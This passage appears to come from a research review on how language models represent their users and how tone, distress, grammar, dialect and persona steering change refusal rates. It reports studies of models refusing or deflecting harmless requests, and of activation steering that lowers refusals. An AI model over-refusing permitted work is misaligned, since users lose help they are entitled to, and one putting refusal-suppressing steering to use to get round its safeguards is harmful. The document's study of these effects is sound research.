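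Garg tested whether adding activations to a baseline improved accuracy, using a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. The baseline was a record of who placed each disc, without the flips. When the classifiers labelled each square black, white or empty, adding the activations changed accuracy from 76.8% to 76.7%. When they labelled it "mine", "theirs" or empty from the view of the player to move, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.9%. The model was therefore tracking the flips, although the black and white labels didn't reveal it. For the user attributes, Garg compared the probes with the wording-only baseline but didn't combine them, so adding the activations could still improve accuracy, by at most 8 points for gender.

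### What one emoji does to a gender probe

The floors show that the text contains stylistic cues, but not that the probes respond to them. A LessWrong post, *What gives you away* (2026), tested whether they do. It rebuilt the Harvard probes for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, and wrote 48 neutral messages on topics such as travel and cooking. It then changed one feature of a message at a time, which gave 520 pairs of messages.

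Adding a single emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Typing in lowercase or leaving out punctuation lowered the predicted education level in 7% of pairs, and typos did so in 8%. More complex grammar raised it. Expanding contractions ("I'm" to "I am") had almost no effect on any predicted attribute, so the probes don't respond to every change in formality. The results were similar on three other models.

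This fits both a model that infers its user from style and probes that have only learned which styles the role-players used. Some individual readings favour the second explanation. The gender probe gave a neutral question a 0.94 probability of coming from a male user. "As a mum of three" lowered this only to 0.50. "My husband and I" scored 0.97, slightly higher than "My wife and I" at 0.95. On the probe's log-odds scale, "my husband" moved the reading about as far toward male as the average emoji moved it toward female. A system reasoning about the user's gender would be unlikely to weigh the evidence this way. These are single phrases, though, and the author doubts that "my husband" would still score higher than "my wife" in a larger sample.

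The author also checked whether each probe tracks the user or the conversation in general. The probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status seemed to track the user. The mood probe only partly separated the user's own emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation.

### Conversations that real people wrote

One way to address the wording-only baselines is to test probes on text that nobody wrote to reveal an attribute. In a 2025 follow-up to the Harvard work, Chen and colleagues applied probes trained on role-played conversations to comments by Reddit users who had stated their gender. Without further training, the probes identified the users' gender correctly 89.5% of the time.

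The score on Reddit comments is better evidence than a high score on more role-play, because cues peculiar to the role-players would not help on Reddit. But wording alone could still explain it. People mention husbands and wives on Reddit too, so an n-gram classifier might transfer just as well. Training one on the same role-plays and testing it on the same comments would show whether it does. How impressive the score is also depends on the sample's gender balance. If 80% of the commenters were men, always guessing "male" would score 80%.

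In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce changed both the text and the target. Their target was what a model *assumes* about its user, which may differ from the truth. They call this a *revealed belief* and infer it from the model's behaviour. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan.

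One tool for reading a model's beliefs about its user is a *decoder*, a copy of the language model trained to answer questions about the original's activations. In one training example, an instruction states that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat. The decoder receives only the activations from the user's question, which doesn't mention exercise. To answer correctly, it has to use information that the model carried forward from the instruction. Word counts from the question alone would presumably not reveal how often the user exercises. But because the instruction states the attribute, these examples show that a model retains stated information about a user, not that it infers anything from style.

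The harder test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations with people who also filled in a survey about themselves. Choi and colleagues kept the conversations in which Llama-3.1-8B gave the user the same gender when prompted to write the user's Wikipedia infobox and obituary. The decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the gender in the model's infobox and obituary 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' actual genders did.

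The gap between 61% and 73% shows that the decoder's answers follow the model's assumptions, including its mistakes. Both scores are far below the Harvard gender probe's 94%, although the model, method and selection of conversations all differ. Real users give much weaker signs of their gender than role-players do.

The wording alone could still explain the 73%. The model's assumptions came from the text, so an n-gram classifier trained to predict them might do equally well. Choi and colleagues compared their decoder with linear probes and direct questions, both of which depend on the language model. The decoder is also a full language model, so it could recover some of the user's words from the activations and infer the gender from those words. Because it started as a copy of the model it reads, its inferences would tend to resemble the original's. The decoder did better than direct questioning,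 which is some evidence against this, but models often avoid stating the gender they infer, which would lower the score for direct questions anyway.

Holmov and colleagues also use a model's own answers as the labels, in a method called *belief self-distillation*. They give the model a natural conversation, followed by multiple-choice questions about the user with varied wording and a rotating order of answers. They then compress the activation at the end of the conversation from 4,096 numbers to 128. A second copy of the model gets the questions without the conversation, and its only information about the user comes from the 128 numbers, which are added to its activations. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

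With these labels, probes did much better on natural conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 0.70 from the full activations and 0.67 from the compressed ones, compared with 0.43 for the probes trained on explicit cues. The baseline was a probe on random vectors, which contain no information about the conversation. Beating it shows that the activations contain information about the answers, but not that they contain more than an n-gram classifier trained on 50,000 conversations would find. For intent, such a classifier could score high, because it could get many of the labels right just by recognising the style of the adversarial prompts in the data.

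### Changing the activations and leaving the text alone

If changing a model's activations along a user-persona direction changes its reply to the same prompt, an n-gram classifier can't explain the change, because its output depends only on the prompt's wording. But the direction may still represent a tone, a topic or a set of words instead of the user.

The 2025 follow-up by Chen and colleagues used *causal mediation analysis*, which tests whether a cause works through a particular intermediate step. They measured how the attributes of role-played users changed the probes' readings. Then, over 120 requests, they moved the activations along the probes' weight vectors and measured how the replies changed. The changes matched those from stating the user's attributes in the prompt. As they gradually raised the reading for socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items.

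These results are hard to explain unless the directions affect the model's behaviour, but the directions could still represent something other than the user. Role-played wealthy users presumably talk about expensive things, so the direction for socioeconomic status may be partly a direction for luxury. Adding it would then raise the prices regardless of how the model represents the user. Stating that the user is rich would also introduce the idea of luxury, so the match between the effects of the statement and the direction doesn't show whether the direction represents the user or luxury. A better test would use a wealthy user who is booking a cheap hostel for a student. If the probe tracks the user, its reading should stay high even though the conversation is about low prices.

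*What gives you away* describes a small case with the same ambiguity. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a long flight. Adding an emoji switched the gender reading from male to female, and the reply became more concerned with anxiety and reassurance. Steering the activations back toward male, with the emoji still in place, removed the extra reassurance. The model may give more reassurance to users it takes to be women, or the gender direction may contain some emotional tone, in which case steering along it would remove the reassurance directly.

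In one test of their decoders, Choi and colleagues adjusted the model's activations in small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, for example Lebanon instead of Switzerland for the user's country, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. It mostly did when the decoder read every layer. When the decoder read only a middle layer, the behaviour changed much less, even though the two decoders were about equally accurate at reading user attributes. A decoder's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether it had found something the model uses.

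In the second test, the researchers looked for neurons, the units inside each layer, that made the model treat a user as French, Indian or South Korean. They found 14, 26 and 8, respectively. Strengthening the French neurons made the model more likely to give France as the country of a user whose message suggested another country. The decoder's answers shifted with the model's, although it had not been trained on such interventions. A baseline that uses only the wording could not reproduce this shift, because the message stayed the same. It is less clear whether the neurons represent a French *user* or just France, since either would make the model write "France" in the user's biography.

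For belief self-distillation, the compressed direction changed the model's answers about its user, but this is somewhat weak evidence because the direction was trained to change answers to that kind of question. Refusals are a more independent test because they were not used in training. Steering the inferred intent toward benign lowered refusals much more than a random direction did, while a gender direction had about the same effect as the random one. The reduction in refusals therefore probably depends on which user attribute is changed. Tone could still explain the result, because the directions for intent and interaction style align closely.

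## What emotion, politeness and phrasing do to refusals when the request stays the same

Tone can explain why a model refuses one kind of user more than another only if changing the tone alone changes the refusal rate enough to account for the difference. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests from suspicious users and 10% from trusted ones. If writing the same requests rudely instead of politely adds 2 points to the refusal rate, tone accounts for about a tenth of the 20-point gap, but if it adds 15 points, tone accounts for most of it. Measuring this requires experiments that keep the request the same and change only how the user writes it.

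Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, are the most informative about how tone affects refusals. Models seldom refuse ordinary requests and usually refuse plainly harmful ones, so a change of tone has less room to alter the refusal rate for either kind.

### Distress

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, took 512 requests from four public safety benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. They made two versions of each request that differed only in an opening remark about the user's feelings, such as "I feel overwhelmed by anxiety as I put this into words" in one and "I remain composed as I put this into words" in the other.

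They wrote 48 pairs of openings. In the six pairs they print, the openings differ by at most two words in length, so length is unlikely to explain a difference in refusals. A human rater and GPT-4o scored the distressed versions 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale. In a sample of 64 complete pairs, neither rater found that the opening had changed the request.

Half of the requests served to find a refusal direction in each model. The other half, 128 benign and 128 harmful, gave these results:

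| Model | Benign requests refused, calm | Benign requests refused, distressed | Change in activations, benign | Change in activations, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.23% | 21.35% | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.73% | 22.92% | +0.21 | +0.01 |

The last two columns show how far distress moved the average activation toward refusal, in standard deviations of the calm requests' scores. Both models refused nearly all the harmful requests, whether calm or distressed, so distress could hardly raise the refusal rate. The activations for those requests could still have moved, but they barely did.

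The percentages are averages over three benchmarks of unequal size. Converting them back to counts gives 22 refusals by Llama on the 128 calm versions and 25 on the distressed ones, a difference well within chance. Qwen's refusals rose from 8 to 27, which is too large a change to put down to chance. Yet the activations moved by similar amounts along the refusal direction in both models, so the size of that shift was a poor guide to how much the behaviour would change.

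The way Miao and colleagues counted refusals may be part of the explanation. They counted a reply as a refusal if it had a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" near the start. As they acknowledge, this also counts replies that open with an apology and then answer the question. Replies to distressed users are more likely to open that way ("I'm sorry you're going through this"), so the method could inflate the refusal count for those users in particular.

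A second analysis suggests that the phrase rule counted some of Qwen's answers as refusals. The researchers sorted the replies to the distressed benign requests into direct answers, answers with some sympathy, sympathy without an answer, and explicit refusals. By this sorting, Llama gave 25 explicit refusals, the same number as under the phrase rule. Qwen gave only 8, plus 10 replies that offered sympathy but no answer, so at least 9 of the 27 replies that the rule counted as refusals must have answered the question.

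The paper doesn't report the same analysis for the calm versions. If the phrase rule was accurate for those, Qwen left 8 calm requests and 18 distressed ones unanswered. Distress would then have led to ten more unanswered requests rather than 19, and the increase would consist entirely of sympathetic deflections, not explicit refusals.

The researchers also tested whether the shift in activations contributes to the refusals. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many recurring patterns called features. They measured the average effect of distress on 32 refusal-related features and subtracted it from the activations for distressed requests. On Qwen, refusals counted by the phrase rule fell by 4.17 points, compared with 1.57 points for a random set of features and none for a random direction. On Llama, the count fell by one. A much stronger version lowered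 refusals further, but on Llama it also cut refusals of the calm requests from 18.23% to 4.17%, so it was suppressing refusal in general rather than just undoing the effect of distress.

#### Is distress a tone or a fact about the user?

"I feel overwhelmed by anxiety" has negative sentiment, but it also describes the user. One benign request was for a story whose main character uses heroin. Qwen wrote the story when the user felt emotionally level, but when the user reported powerful anxiety, it declined and recommended a health professional or a support group. Qwen may have inferred that the user was vulnerable, or it may refuse more whenever words like "anxiety" appear near words like "heroin".

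The experiment can't separate these explanations because the distressed person is always the user. An opening such as "My sister feels overwhelmed by anxiety" would use most of the same emotional words to describe someone else. If refusals rose just as much, sentiment would be the better explanation.

There is also no version without an opening remark, so distress may have raised refusals or calm may have lowered them. In the nearest substitute, each model first restated the distressed request in neutral words and then answered its own restatement. Qwen then refused 3.64% of benign requests and Llama 12.50%, as measured by the phrase rule, and both rates were lower than for the calm versions. Perhaps any remark about feelings adds some refusals, but restating a request can also make it sound more innocent, which would lower refusals too.

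A final variation wove the distress into the request instead of putting it first. By the phrase rule, refusals fell to 7.26% for Llama and 5.65% for Qwen. But replies that offered sympathy without an answer rose from 5 of 128 to 34 of 124 for Llama, and from 10 of 128 to 36 of 124 for Qwen. Overall, the share of requests left unanswered rose from 23% to 33% for Llama and from 14% to 31% for Qwen. Counting only refusals would therefore make woven-in distress look less harmful than a distressed opening, even though it left more requests unanswered. Neither comparison isolates the effect of where the distress appears, because Qwen rewrote the requests and there was no calm version of the rewrites.

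### Politeness and rudeness

The clearest figures on politeness come from older OpenAI models. *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with requests for social media posts that a fictional spreader of disinformation might write, on topics such as vaccines and climate change. The researchers worded the request politely, neutrally and impolitely, and checked 19,800 replies by hand. GPT-3.5 produced disinformation 94% of the time when asked politely, 77% when asked neutrally and 28% when asked impolitely. The figures for GPT-4 were 100%, 99% and 94%.

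A drop from 94% to 28% is large enough to account for many persona effects, but there are several reasons not to credit it to politeness alone:

- Each tone had a single wording, so thousands of replies tell us about three sentences. The impolite one begins "I do not have time to waste, just give me", which expresses hurry and contains no insult.
- The researchers got the wordings by asking GPT-3.5 for a polite version that it would be likely to fulfil and an impolite one that it would be unlikely to fulfil. This selects for the result.
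- An accurate post counted as a failure in the same way as a refusal, so the figures don't measure refusals alone.

The effect also depended on the system message, the instruction a developer gives a model before the conversation. The figures above are for "You are an AI assistant". With "You are a helpful assistant", GPT-3.5 complied in 96%, 96% and 94% of cases, so changing one word almost eliminated the effect of tone.

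Tests of tone on newer models have mostly measured accuracy. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, added a very polite or very rude sentence to multiple-choice questions from six subjects and gave them to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The rude sentence was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Of 54 comparisons between tones, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. The largest of these four differences in accuracy was 3.2 points. Cai and colleagues leave compliance with safety rules to future work, and their result doesn't settle whether tone affects refusals, because a model can be equally accurate under every tone and still refuse more often under some.

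Extreme tones are also unusual in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies users' tone toward an AI in 250,000 conversations as blunt (terse commands or bare requests) in 81.5%, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. A persona study that contrasts courteous users with insulting ones therefore compares two small minorities, and a direction built from them may not describe the blunt majority well.

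### Commands, questions and conditionals

Polite English often changes the grammar of a request. "Check this" is a command, while "Could you please check this?" is a question. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Mood Matters* that grammar by itself affects refusals. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, all written as commands, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning.

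The small model Gemma-2 2B refused 25 of the 100 harmless requests when they were phrased as commands, 30 when they were declarative statements and 8 when they were conditionals. It refused 16 when they were questions in the present tense, 17 in the past tense and 16 in the future tense. Phrasing also affected refusals of harmful requests in all 16 models tested. A classifier based on the models' activations identified harmful requests about equally well in every form, with an accuracy of around 70%. The models apparently represented the harm to the same extent in every form, but the form affected whether they refused.

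To test causation, Klerings and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that is more active on commands and amplified it on requests in the other forms. Gemma then refused between 49% and 66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered. It also refused 100% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with 18% when randomly chosen features were amplified. The feature comes from the model's early layers, and its automatically generated label mentions only imperative verbs and commands, so a surface property of the prompt can evidently make a model more likely to refuse.

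In a control experiment on everyday requests, the researchers found no evidence that phrasing a request as a command causes refusals by itself. They think the model learned to refuse requests that both seem harmful and look like commands, because most of its training examples had both features. In three public collections of training data, between 59% and 87% of the English prompts they classified ended in a command. When they trained a small Llama model on safety examples in varied grammatical forms, the gaps between forms shrank considerably.

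This complicates the politeness results, because Vinay and colleagues' polite wording was a question ("Would you please provide") and their neutral one a command ("Write an example"). Grammar could therefore account for some of the difference between 94% and 77%. It is less likely to explain the fall from 77% to 28%, because both of those wordings contain a command. Klerings and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which emotional wording or exaggerated politeness made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Miao and colleagues found the opposite for distress in benign requests, so whether emotion makes models more or less willing to answer may depend on the emotion and the request.

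### Dialect and a stated identity

Dialect on its own seems to have a small effect on refusals. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused to judge the writer for 42% of tweets in African American English and 39% of tweets in standard English. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused for tweets in either dialect. The dialect was in the tweets and not in the user's own request, so the result is only indirect evidence about user personas.

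Haq and Saldías put the dialect in the user's instruction. African American English barely changed how often Gemma-3-12B evaded requests, and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, lowered evasions to 0.7%. Stating an identity had a far larger effect, with evasions rising from about 4% to 28% when the user said he was Black.

Much of this apparent persona effect doesn't depend on which identity the user stated. We calculate from the published totals that the model evaded about 19% of requests when the user said he was White or Singaporean. So roughly 15 points of the 24-point rise for Black users also appeared for the other two groups. The remaining 9 points depend on the user being Black.

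The other 15 points may reflect confusion about the task. Of the 1,743 replies that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, only 38 were explicit. The rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. Each task was an unfinished sentence to complete, and an introduction like "I'm White Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this" may have made it less clear what the model was supposed to do. A persona study that compared an introduced user with an anonymous one would count this confusion as an effect of identity. Giving the comparison user an equally long introduction would remove most of the problem.

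### Persona compared with phrasing, task and model

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models about 127,000 prompts each, drawn from combinations of 15 personas, nine phrasings and three tasks. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and how offensive it is. All the requests were safe, so every refusal was a mistake.

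The choice of model affected refusal rates most. Averaged over the three tasks, they ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 45% for Llama2-13B. The task had the second-largest effect, with average rates of 1.4% for the logic task and 14.7% for offensiveness. Persona came third, with rates from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person, and phrasing had the smallest effect. The researchers conclude that earlier work has probably overestimated persona effects.

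One problem with applying this ranking to user personas is that the study's prompts ask the model to guess a group's opinion, not to respond to a user from that group. They ask how "a Black person" or "a Muslim person" would classify a text. Adding a persona therefore changes the request itself, and a model may refuse because of the stereotyping. So the study doesn't show how much a model's representation of its user affects refusals.

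Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted both the wording of the question and the form of the answer as phrasing. Some prompts left the answer open and others demanded a single label. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the open prompts but only 17% of all prompts. If the three answer formats were about equally common, nearly all of its refusals came from the open ones. Gemma2-9B followed the same pattern, refusing 40% of the open prompts and 13% overall. Llama2-13B went the other way, refusing 74% of the open prompts and 87% overall. These opposite effects partly cancel when averaged over models, which is one reason phrasing ranks last. Within a single model, answer format can matter more than persona. Adding a persona raised Qwen1.5-32B's refusals on this task by 17 points, compared with the 35-point gap between its refusal rates on open prompts and on all prompts.

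This study also identified refusals using a list of opening phrases, and such lists can go out of date. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), more than 90% of refusals by early-2024 models included an apology, compared with 0–4% for early-2026 models. A rule that relies on "sorry" would miss most refusals by a current model and still count sympathetic answers to distressed users as refusals.

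### Which surface features change refusals

| Feature | Direction of the effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distress stated by the user | More refusals or deflections of benign requests | Clear on one of two models, though smaller than the headline figure; mixed with a fact about the user |
| Politeness | Polite requests more often fulfilled, impolite ones less often | Large on GPT-3.5, slight on GPT-4; one wording per tone, and only for disinformation |
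| Grammatical form | Commands refused more often than questions or conditionals | Strong for suspicious-sounding requests, with a causal test; no sign of it for everyday ones |
| Answer format | Depends on the model | Large within some models, on classification tasks |
| Dialect | Small and inconsistent | One model that evaded and rarely refused outright |
| Formality | Unknown | No direct test found |
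| Length | Unknown | No direct test found; Miao and colleagues held it roughly constant |

The evidence is strongest for an effect of grammatical form on refusals, which researchers who match their prompts for politeness may not think to check. Gemma-2 2B's refusal rate on harmless requests differed by 17 points between commands and conditionals. If the trusted users in a persona study ask "Could you explain" and the suspicious ones write "Tell me", a model could refuse the two groups at rates that far apart without representing the user at all.

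## A persona study whose answer format and control vector can be checked

A researcher can keep a user's grammar and tone out of a direction by giving the model the same question twice and changing only the answer that follows. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built their user-persona directions this way in 2024. They also built a direction for a user who prefers coffee to tea, which should not affect refusals, and published the response rates for it. Their two chatbots, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B, are old, so we can learn little about current models from the rates. But we can use the tables to check how much of a persona direction's effect could come from how they built it.

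### The same question with opposite answers

For each persona, a Google language model wrote about 100 statements that such a user might make, such as "I value intellectual integrity" for a curious person. It reworded each statement as a question, such as "Do I look for evidence to support my beliefs?", with the choices "Yes" and "No" labelled A and B. The researchers ran each question once with the letter for "Yes" as the answer and once with the letter for "No", and subtracted the second run's activation from the first's. The persona's direction is the average of these differences over all the questions.

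Both runs use the same question, so its politeness, formality, sentiment and length cancel out. Most persona studies have looser controls. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that read images, also describes the method as the more controlled option, but points out that the direction comes from multiple-choice answers and then has to work on open-ended replies.

The researchers randomised which letter stood for "Yes", so the subtraction leaves A minus B in half the questions and B minus A in the other half, and the two cancel in the average. But it also leaves "Yes" minus "No" in every question, and that doesn't cancel. So the altruism direction is an altruism part plus a "Yes" part, and the selfishness direction is a selfishness part plus the same "Yes" part.

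One remedy is to word half the questions so that "No" is the altruistic answer, as in "Do I keep everything for myself?" In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) balanced "Yes" and "No" in this way, and also balanced the answer letters. Their models were still generally easier to steer toward the target answer when it was "Yes", though this varied between datasets. Balancing the questions removes "Yes" from the direction, but a model can still be easier to steer toward "Yes" than toward "No".

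### What the directions have in common

A two-number example shows how a shared "Yes" component affects the cosine similarity between persona directions. Suppose the first number in each direction represents altruism and the second represents "Yes". The altruism direction is (1, 2) and the selfishness direction is (−1, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, even though the personas are opposites. Reversing the selfishness direction gives a second altruism direction, (1, −2), whose cosine similarity with the first is −0.6. These two directions have the same meaning but point largely opposite ways, because one came from "Yes" and the other from "No".

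Ghandeharioun and colleagues found this pattern in Llama. They compared three prosocial directions (curious, altruistic and power-avoidant) with the reversed directions for the opposite personas (close-minded, selfish and power-seeking). Directions built on "Yes" resembled one another whatever persona they represented, so the grid of similarities looked like a checkerboard. The researchers describe form as influencing the early layers and meaning as influencing the later ones. But the checkerboard was more pronounced in the middle layers, where they steered, than in the early ones.

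Directions built on "Yes" did group by meaning when compared only with each other. The early layers showed no grouping, but from the middle layers onward the prosocial directions began to separate from the antisocial ones. The directions therefore contain more than the answer format. However, the groups could reflect good and bad answers in general instead of good and bad users. Questions about someone else, such as "Does my neighbour exploit people?", would help test this. If they gave much the same direction, that direction would not be specific to the user.

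The "Yes" part also affects comparisons with refusal. The researchers built a refusal direction and a "fulfilment" direction, for willingness to answer, from the same type of question. The two have opposite meanings, yet their cosine similarity was positive in every layer tested, ranging from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. If each direction combines a shared part with a part for meaning, and only the meaning parts are opposite, a cosine of 0.4 implies that the shared part makes up 70% of each direction's squared length. Some of this similarity may come from faulty questions. The published example turns the refusal statement "You do not see it fit to respond" into "Do you see it fit to respond?", so answering "Yes" means willingness.

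The persona directions had an average cosine of 0.59 with the refusal direction, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Unrelated directions would average close to zero. But we would also expect an average of 0.59 if the same "Yes" part made up 59% of the squared length of every direction, including the refusal direction, and the remainders were unrelated. The average is therefore no evidence that the personas are related to refusal.

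Selfishness had the highest cosine similarity with refusal (0.88) and the largest effect on refusals, and the researchers conclude that geometry predicts a persona's effect. The prediction is rough, since power-seeking (0.76) was slightly closer to refusal than unlawfulness (0.74) but had a smaller effect. Similarity to the refusal direction also can't fully explain the effects, because subtracting the refusal direction itself raised Llama's response rate by only 3 points, compared with 14 for selfishness.

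Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works better when the differences within the training pairs point the same way. Here every pair's difference includes "Yes" minus "No", so the differences would agree to some extent even if the model represented no persona, and their agreement alone can't show that the direction encodes one.

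### Persona directions compared with the coffee direction

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the directions on 100 requests, about 90 of them harmful, and had a language model judge whether each reply started to answer or showed willingness to do so. Without steering, Llama answered 39 of the requests. The table gives the percentage answered when they added each direction and when they subtracted it. The *swing* is the first percentage minus the second, so a positive swing means adding the direction led to more answers than subtracting it.

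| Persona | Llama, added | Llama, subtracted | Llama swing | Gemma, added | Gemma, subtracted | Gemma swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers coffee (control) | 45 | 40 | +5 | 78 | 58 | +20 |
| Curious | 39 | 34 | +5 | 82 | 58 | +24 |
| Altruistic | 38 | 38 | 0 | 81 | 64 | +17 |
| Power-avoidant | 41 | 35 | +6 | 66 | 54 | +12 |
| Law-abiding | 38 | 34 | +4 | 64 | 54 | +10 |
| Close-minded | 31 | 48 | −17 | 55 | 71 | −16 |
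| Selfish | 23 | 53 | −30 | 59 | 61 | −2 |
| Power-seeking | 30 | 42 | −12 | 79 | 58 | +21 |
| Unlawful | 32 | 48 | −16 | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| In favour of AI | 36 | 39 | −3 | 81 | 63 | +18 |
| Against AI | 36 | 40 | −4 | 79 | 62 | +17 |

On Llama, all four antisocial directions had larger swings than the coffee direction, with the opposite sign. Of the prosocial directions, only power-avoidance had a larger swing than coffee, by one point. Adding the coffee direction led to more answers than adding any of the persona directions. The results are therefore evidence that something in the antisocial directions affects refusals, but not that Llama answers more readily when it represents its user as altruistic or law-abiding.

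With 100 requests, each swing has a standard error of about 7 points if we treat the two runs as separate samples. The real error is probably smaller because both runs used the same requests. The 30-point swing for selfishness is far too large to be chance, the 12-point swing for power-seeking might be chance, and the coffee swing is consistent with no effect. Judging the replies also added some noise. Human raters agreed only modestly on which replies were harmful, at 0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and including the model's judgements lowered this to 0.378. Random judging mistakes would tend to shrink the differences between directions, so they are unlikely to explain the antisocial effect.

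For Gemma, the researchers tried each direction at many layers, one at a time, and counted a request as answered if any attempt produced an answer. This raises all the rates, so they aren't comparable with Llama's, and the results include no rate for Gemma without steering. On Gemma, the coffee direction had a larger swing than eight of the ten personas, and more than twice that of the refusal direction, which was −9. Ghandeharioun and colleagues list the coffee result as an exception to an otherwise consistent pattern, along with power-seeking, which led to more answers when added. But a control that moves refusals by 20 points makes the other swings on Gemma hard to interpret. Without the coffee result, for example, the altruism swing of 17 would look like good evidence of a persona effect.

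### Estimating the part that all the directions share

Llama answered an average of 39% of requests when the researchers added a prosocial direction and about 48% when they subtracted the opposite antisocial one, although the two changes should be equivalent. They suggest that language models may represent opposite concepts asymmetrically. A "Yes" component shared by both directions would also produce a gap, because adding the prosocial direction adds "Yes" and subtracting the antisocial one subtracts it.

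We can estimate the size of such a shared part from the published swings, though the paper does not include this calculation. Suppose each swing is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for all personas, and a persona part, which is equally large for prosocial and antisocial personas but has the opposite sign. The shared part is then half the sum of the prosocial and antisocial average swings, and the persona part is half their difference.

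| | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prosocial swing | +3.75 | +15.75 |
| Average antisocial swing | −18.75 | +0.75 |
| Shared part (half the sum) | −7.5 | +8.25 |
| Persona part (half the difference) | ±11.25 | ±7.5 |
| Coffee swing | +5 | +20 |
| Average of the two swings for attitude to AI | −3.5 | +17.5 |

By this estimate, the shared part is two thirds the size of the persona part on Llama and slightly larger than the persona part on Gemma. It also has opposite signs in the two models, so if it comes from "Yes", then "Yes" made Llama refuse more and Gemma refuse less.

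The coffee result gives us reason to doubt the estimate. If a preference for coffee does not affect refusals, the coffee swing should equal the shared part, but it is about 12 points higher on both models. Perhaps a user who talks about hot drinks seems as harmless as an altruistic one, rather than neutral. Alternatively, the assumption that the persona parts are equal and opposite may be wrong. In that case we should subtract the coffee swing from the others, which leaves the prosocial personas at −1 on Llama and −4 on Gemma, and the antisocial ones at −24 and −19. Only antisocial personas would then have much effect, and their effect would be similar on both models.

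The two directions for attitudes to AI make the second explanation somewhat more likely. They are opposites, but their swings differ by only one point on each model, so whatever changes the refusals is common to both. On Gemma, both swings are about 18 points, close to coffee's 20, which suggests that almost any direction built this way makes Gemma answer more. On Llama, the AI and coffee swings scatter around zero, so the −7.5 may mostly reflect stronger antisocial directions instead of the answer format. With so few controls, though, a chance result for one of them could change the conclusion.

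Subtracting an antisocial persona's swing from that of its prosocial opposite cancels whatever part the two share. On Llama, the differences for the four pairs are 18, 20, 22 and 30 points, all in the expected direction. On Gemma, three of the four are in the expected direction (10, 19 and 40 points), but power-avoidance falls 9 points below power-seeking. So the yes/no format doesn't account for the difference between prosocial and antisocial personas on Llama, and the evidence on Gemma is weaker.

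In a second set of results, the researchers put the identity statements in front of the request and didn't steer, which avoids the yes/no contrast. Llama answered an average of 39.5% of requests after prosocial statements, 42% after statements about coffee and 23.5% after antisocial ones. Again there was an antisocial effect but no prosocial one. But the statements bring back the differences in content and sentiment that the yes/no questions had removed. They also made Llama refuse harmless requests, as introductions did in the study by Haq and Saldías. Both sets of statements about AI lowered the answer rate too, to 30% and 25%.

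### Answers the model already expects

A model may give "Yes" a higher probability than "No" as the answer to "Do I help others?" and a lower one as the answer to "Do I break the law?" If so, the prosocial directions also point from unexpected to expected answers, and the antisocial directions point from expected to unexpected ones. Neither our subtraction nor a balanced set of questions would remove this difference, because the altruistic answer would be the expected one however the question was worded.

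Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, show that a direction can track how probable an answer is under the model instead of the concept the direction is labelled with. They trained probes to identify correct answers on three sets of questions. When the model assigned higher probability to the correct answers in the training examples, the probes did better on new questions than a simple baseline. When it assigned them lower probability, the probes did worse than the baseline in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, even though the labels were correct in both cases.

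Expectation alone doesn't explain the Llama refusals well. In steering experiments on a small Gemma model, Yu and colleagues found that adding a direction toward likelier answers pushed the model toward whichever answer it already preferred. Llama already refused 61% of the requests, so adding an antisocial direction should have made it refuse less, but it refused more.

The model's expectations could still explain why the antisocial directions had larger effects than the prosocial ones. Yu and colleagues also found that a larger gap between likely and unlikely answers produces a longer direction, which steers more strongly. Equalising the lengths removed much of the difference in strength. If Llama had stronger expectations about lawbreaking than about curiosity, the unlawful direction would be longer and so have a larger effect. Comparing the directions at equal length would test this,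 and the model's probability of "Yes" for each question would measure the strength of its expectations.

### The true-or-false check

Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted to confirm that the directions change how the model characterizes its user. They gave Llama a conversation in which the user says only "Hi" and the reply begins by stating that the user has a given persona's characteristics. They then compared the model's scores for "true" and "false" as the next word. Adding the persona's direction generally raised the score for "true" relative to "false", and subtracting it did the reverse.

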